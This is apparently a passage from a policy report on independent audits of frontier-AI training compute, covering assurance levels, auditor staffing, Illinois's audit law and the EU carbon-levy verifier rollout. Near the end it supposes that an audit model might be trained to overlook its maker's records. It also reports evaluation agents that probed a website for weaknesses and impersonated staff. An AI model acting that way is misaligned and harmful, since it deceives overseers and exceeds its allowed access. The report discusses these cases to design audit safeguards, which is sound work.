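Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. There is a similar argument for starting compute audits with limited assurance, because auditors have no established methods and developers' records may not yet be good enough for a positive opinion. A limited audit could still find an honest mistake, such as a missing stage of training, and help auditors and developers learn what evidence they need. It would also take less time from the few people qualified to do it.

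The main objection to limited assurance is that readers may mistake it for a stronger opinion. A developer could announce that an independent auditor had reviewed its compute report, and few people would notice that the auditor had reported only that it found nothing suspicious. Because limited assurance has no minimum amount of testing, a developer could also look for the auditor who planned to do the least. Both problems would be worse near the threshold, where the AI Office has to decide whether the developer's extra duties apply, and a limited assurance opinion would be little help with that decision.

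Temporary arrangements can also last. In November 2025, the IAASB's guide still described limited assurance as the EU's requirement for the first years of sustainability reporting. Three months later, EU lawmakers removed the planned move to reasonable assurance.

The level could instead depend on the claim and on what the regulator has to decide. If a developer reports 5 × 10^25 FLOP and accepts the extra duties, limited assurance about the total is probably enough. If it reports 9 × 10^24 and claims to be exempt, the auditor should have to reach reasonable assurance or state that the evidence is insufficient. The IAASB allows auditors to give different levels for different parts of one report, provided that readers can tell which level applies to which part. A single opinion could therefore give:

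- reasonable assurance that the declared run's total is free from material misstatement;
- limited assurance that the developer had no other reportable runs on the clusters it listed; and
- no assurance about any other clusters.

The auditor should also have to publish a short description of its tests, including how many blocks of chip-hours it checked and whether any evidence came from outside the company. To stop limited assurance from becoming permanent by default, the law could set a date after which auditors must give reasonable assurance for every declared run, unless lawmakers vote to postpone that date.

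## Where enough qualified auditors could come from

Developers could meet a deadline for reasonable assurance only if they could find auditors qualified to give it. The number of auditors a scheme would need is fairly easy to estimate, but it is harder to find people who understand both auditing and large clusters, and to keep several firms in business on a few dozen audits a year.

### How much work there would be

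Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Twelve developers made them, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounting for 19. The list runs from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about the middle of 2025, or roughly 15 models a year. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the US state laws.

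The true number could be higher or lower. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. It inferred many of the others from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it could not rule out another 22 models, so outsiders cannot be sure which developers would need an auditor.

The count also depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a median forecast of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, an increase of almost 70 a year. Its low and high scenarios for 2030 were 61 and 528. If lawmakers instead kept raising the threshold so that it stayed at a tenth of the compute used in the largest run, the median forecast implies about 11 new models above it in 2030, with a range from 3 to 56.

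For a first estimate of staffing, suppose that 15 developers each submit two compute reports a year and that four people need three weeks to audit each one. That is 60 person-days per report:

15 × 2 × 60 = 1,800 person-days

If each auditor has 180 days a year for audits after holidays, training and administration, this work would take ten full-time auditors. The table gives the number for other assumptions.

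| Developers | Reports each | Person-days per report | Total person-days | Full-time people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 60 | 1,800 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 60 | 960 | 5 |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 3,600 | 20 |
| 15 | 4 | 60 | 3,600 | 20 |
| 15 | 2 | 20 | 600 | 3 |
| 15 | 2 | 150 | 4,500 | 25 |
| 30 | 4 | 150 | 18,000 | 100 |

The length of an audit is the least certain input. Twenty days might be enough for a run on rented chips with tidy records, while a first audit of a developer's own clusters could take 150 days or more. But even with all the high assumptions combined, as in the last row, the audits would require only about 100 people.

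### Twenty people in four firms

The estimate of ten people covers only the first audit of each report. An independent reviewer might need six days per report, or 180 days a year. Repeating six audits as a check would take another 360 days. An accreditation body would need 90 days if it witnessed ten audits for five days each and spent two days reviewing the files of each of the other 20. These additions bring the total to 2,430 person-days, or between 13 and 14 full-time people.

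A market with competing firms needs more people than that, because each firm must have a complete team. Suppose four firms each employ five people, including two who can lead audits in rotation. Those 20 people would share 2,340 days of work, excluding the accreditation body's 90, so each would spend about 117 days a year on compute audits.

Some of the spare time would be useful because developers might release several models in the same few months. If half of the 30 reports needed auditing in one quarter, the first audits alone would occupy all 20 people. The spare time would also help if a firm closed. The other three could supply 2,700 days a year, which is still enough, but if a second firm closed, the remaining two could supply only 1,800.

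The firms might struggle to survive on this work. At an illustrative €1,500 per person-day, 2,340 days would bring in about €3.5 million a year, or €175,000 for each of the 20 people. That would have to cover offices, insurance and secure computers as well as salaries, and AI developers could easily outbid the firms for their staff. The €300,000 fee per audit used earlier would bring in about three times as much. Fees at that level could support competitive salaries and would be only about 0.3% of the cost of a €100 million training run.

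A single public team would avoid the duplication, which is another reason for the AI Office to do the audits. Private firms could solve the problem by selling other services and keeping compute specialists for part of the year. A legally required annual safety audit would be an obvious service to combine with compute audits.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois has created such a requirement in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to Section 10, which deals with how developers manage catastrophic risks. The rules on reporting safety incidents are in another section, so the audit does not cover them. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the act's obligations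 in general. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls.

The act doesn't require auditors to have accreditation or a licence. They need "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, and they must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment may not depend on the audit's result.

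An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring a few AI safety experts as contractors. This makes it easier to find enough auditors by 2028, but the state will have no accreditation body to keep weak firms out. It will have to judge auditors mainly from their reports. Each report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the methods they used, and the lead auditor must sign it. Developers must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

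Compute appears in the act only in the definition of a frontier model, and Section 10 does not require a compute report. An auditor could still ask for training records, arguing that checking the developer's risk framework requires knowing which models it must cover. The act gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, although the developer may insist that they read them on its premises and take no notes.

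That would not help with a developer that understated the compute of all its models. It would not count as a frontier developer, so it would have no auditor to notice the error.

Other US lawmakers are considering stricter rules for auditors. A bipartisan draft of a "Great American AI Act" would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, and Virginia has told state officials to study a similar system (DLA Piper, 2026). Licensing could improve audits but leave developers short of auditors at first.

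Illinois's audits will need many of the same people as compute audits, but they could also provide income for firms that would not survive on compute work alone. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. Adding a compute total to the trial would give auditors some practice at checking one before any law required it.

### Six groups of possible recruits

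**Emissions verifiers** already have the general auditing skills and are used to working under an accreditation body. The 94 accredited firms could provide lead auditors or reviewers, but most of their staff have probably never read a scheduler's log. They will also be busy, because the first verifications for the carbon border levy are due by September 2027.

Financial and IT auditors are far more numerous. They already test access controls, billing systems and changes to records, which are all relevant when a developer rents its chips. A large accounting firm could also keep its compute auditors busy with other work. But Brown says the big firms had trouble with algorithms under the Digital Services Act, and they could have similar trouble with compute. Better counting rules would reduce that problem, but accountants would still need to learn to recognise an implausible utilisation rate.

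**Supercomputing and cloud engineers** seem the most promising source of technical experts. Staff at public supercomputing centres allocate machine time to research projects and track how much each project uses, which is close to what a compute auditor does. They know how schedulers fail and why chips stand idle. They are less likely than former AI company staff to own shares in a developer, and those in public jobs may find an audit firm's pay attractive. Engineers from cloud companies know the billing records better, but some of their employers own stakes in AI developers or build models themselves. Both groups would need training in evidence and independence. Some would also need training in methods such as reinforcement learning, which research centres may rarely run at large scale.

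People who have trained large models at AI companies would need the least technical instruction. They know where a developer might run a job that is left out of the official total. Many could not be lead auditors because they own shares in these companies or recently worked for them, and some might worry about breaking confidentiality agreements with former employers. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for good-faith auditing that follows established practices. A safe harbour might reassure some former employees, but developers would refuse to cooperate unless their trade secrets stayed protected.

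**Independent evaluators** such as METR and Apollo Research already know how to work with developers' confidential information, but they mainly test how models behave and would have to learn to audit records. Epoch AI's researchers have more relevant experience, since they already estimate the training compute of other organisations' models. However, they work mostly from public information, and an audit would require them to test private logs. Epoch AI is also small, so its public estimates, one of the few outside checks on developers' figures, might suffer if it lent two or three people to audit firms.

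Government AI institutes could lend assessors to an accreditation body, which might need only one or two. Their staff understand training runs and can handle sensitive information. If those staff worked as auditors instead, the institutes would compete with private firms and could strain their voluntary arrangements with developers.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) plans a consortium of interested organisations to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI systems. A shared framework would help engineers see what they need to learn to become auditors. To cover compute audits, it would need an addition on logs, chips and counting rules, because most AI assurance deals with other subjects.

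Filling the 20 posts would require people from several groups. A firm of five might combine two auditors from emissions or IT work, two supercomputing engineers and one person who has trained large models. Four such firms would need eight auditors, eight engineers and four model builders. The model builders would probably be the hardest to recruit, since they would have to give up a developer's salary and perhaps sell their shares.

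The tiered accreditation that Brundage and colleagues recommend could let people start on the parts of a compute audit they already understand. An IT auditor might begin by checking cloud invoices and learn about utilisation from the engineers on the team. The first audits would be slow, and audit firms would have to charge clients for the extra time or pay for it themselves.

### How the carbon border levy got its verifiers

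The carbon border levy is a recent example of the EU starting a verification scheme quickly. The levy took full effect on 1 January 2026. Importers can calculate what they owe from default emissions values set by the EU or from the foreign producer's actual emissions, but an accredited verifier must approve the actual figures. The accreditation rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025), which appeared in the EU's official journal only ten days before they began to apply. They save time in three ways:

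- An EU ETS verifier can apply to extend its accreditation to the matching activity groups under the levy, instead of starting again.
- A firm from outside the EU can apply to any national accreditation body that offers the service. A body that cannot take the application must explain why and list others that might.
- Accreditation bodies that had already passed a peer evaluation do not need a new one for the levy.

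These shortcuts did not make verifiers available immediately. By 30 June, 24 accreditation bodies had agreed to take part, but only nine were ready for applications and three were accepting foreign firms, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *CBAM Costs Are Taking Effect, Verification Capacity Lags*. *State-of-play CBAM accreditation*, an undated table apparently from later that summer, lists 14 as ready, though its printed total is 13. By then, four bodies (the Italian, Dutch, Polish and Swedish) were accepting foreign firms.

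The European Commission (2026) published its guidance for verifiers and accreditation bodies on 24 August, almost eight months after the levy took full effect. In July, GMK Center expected the first accreditations around September, but some large firms waited longer. Germany's accreditation body accredited TÜV SÜD, a major inspection company, on 18 November, according to Pollution Online's *TÜV SÜD Receives CBAM Accreditation* (2026). A week later, the British steel certifier CARES announced its accreditation by the Dutch body, according to Haas's *CARES secures accreditation for EU CBAM verification* (2026). The route for foreign firms therefore works, but accreditation took most of the year.

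Officials expected too few verifiers at the start. Luxembourg's environment portal warns of a possible temporary shortage and advises importers to budget for default values in 2026. In February, an association of metal importers asked for three more months, arguing that the world's verifiers could not visit every plant in time, according to SteelOrbis' *EURANIMI calls for CBAM deadline extension* (2026). Verification of the 2026 figures can begin only in January 2027, and importers must submit their declarations by 30 September.

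It had an interest in making the problem sound serious, so its figures should be treated with caution. It said that default values could raise the levy to between €600 and €800 a tonne. Shanghai Metals Market estimated that using them for cold-rolled stainless steel in 2026 would cost about €12 a tonne from mainland China and €18 a tonne from Indonesia. These costs are low because importers at first owe only 2.5% of the full charge. They would reach hundreds of euros a tonne only as that share rises towards 100% in 2034.

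So far, the evidence of a verifier shortage consists of warnings and delays, not counts of producers that could not find a verifier. Those counts would have to wait until 2027, when the visits take place. The 2026 delays had more to do with accreditation bodies not being ready than with a lack of people who could check a steel plant's emissions.

A compute scheme could have both problems. The levy could use existing verifiers because a steel plant in India produces similar evidence to one in Germany, but no existing accreditation covers work that similar to auditing a training run. The AI Office would have to publish its audit guidance and help train assessors well before the first reports were due. Accepting foreign firms would also matter more, because many of the people who understand large training runs work in the United States. For the levy, the Dutch and Swedish accreditation bodies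 have agreements with their counterparts in Turkey and Ukraine. A European body could make a similar agreement with an American one to assess US compute auditors.

The levy's default values could be worth copying too. According to *Accreditation and Verification* by Ireland's EPA, importers must use them if the producer cannot supply a verified report, so the scheme can operate even when verifiers are scarce. The EU adds a mark-up to the defaults to encourage producers to use verified figures, set at 10% for 2026 and rising to 30% in 2028. According to Luxembourg's portal, the rate is lower in 2026 and 2027 because a shortage of verifiers is expected.

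A default for compute could assume a high utilisation rate for every chip-hour available to the run. Suppose a developer used 5,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 60 days. At the 35% utilisation it reports, the total would be about 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. At a default of 60%, the total would be about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. The developer would have a strong reason to book an auditor early, but if all the qualified firms were busy, it would face the extra legal duties through no fault of its own. The default could start at 45% and rise as more auditors qualified, although even 45% would put this run above the threshold.

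### Using AI to trace the logs

AI could reduce the time each audit takes. A model could match scheduler entries with cloud invoices, find jobs missing from the report and recalculate the total under the counting rules. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, and suggest that AI could summarise or analyse information too sensitive for a developer to share directly.

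Suppose log tracing takes 40 of an audit's 60 person-days, and AI reduces this to ten. Thirty audits would then take 900 person-days instead of 1,800, or five full-time people instead of ten. The number of people each firm needs would fall by less, because each would still need a lead auditor, a technical expert and an independent reviewer. Four firms would therefore need at least 12 people between them. AI would reduce the cost of audits more than it would ease the shortage of rare skills, and it could shrink an already small market for audit work.

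AI might be better used to check more of the chip-hours. An auditor samples 41 blocks of them because people cannot trace thousands. A model might trace every block, which would remove the risk of an unrepresentative sample but not the risk of false or missing logs.

Current models still need supervision for this kind of work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The result suggests that a firm should not let a model decide which jobs count, though a model that falls short of that standard can still save an auditor weeks of searching.

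The more awkward objection is that the best models come from the companies that need auditing. An auditor using Claude to examine Anthropic's compute report, or an OpenAI model to examine OpenAI's, would be relying on the audited company's product. The company might have trained the model to overlook certain records. This seems unlikely, since discovery would cause a scandal, but an auditor could hardly rule it out. An unintended bias would be just as hard to detect. Using a competitor's model would avoid this conflict, but the developer's training records would then pass through a rival's system.

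An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, would avoid some of these problems. The auditor could run it on an offline computer in the developer's office, so the logs would not leave the building. Open-weight models are somewhat less capable than the best closed ones. Their makers may also have to submit compute reports, so an auditor should not use a model to audit the company that made it.

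The auditor could also ask the model to write a program that searches the logs, instead of asking it for the total. An engineer on the team could read the program, run it and check that it included every job. A false statement by the model would then matter much less, because the total would come from code that a person had examined. This would take longer than accepting the model's answer, but far less time than tracing every entry by hand.

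An accreditation body could test an AI tool with the same kind of artificial records it uses to test auditors. If the tool found all 30 planted errors, the body could be 95% confident that the tool misses fewer than about 10% of errors like these. The body should run the test twice, once with logs that appear to come from the tool's developer and once with the same logs under another company's name. A difference in the results would be a reason not to use the tool on its developer's reports.

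Giving AI agents access to a developer's records also creates a security risk. Epoch AI reported three incidents in October 2026 in which agents taking part in another organisation's safety evaluation probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, though they did not reach any private data. A compute auditor's agent would start with access to some of the most valuable records in the industry, so it should have a read-only copy of the logs and no way to send messages outside the audit.
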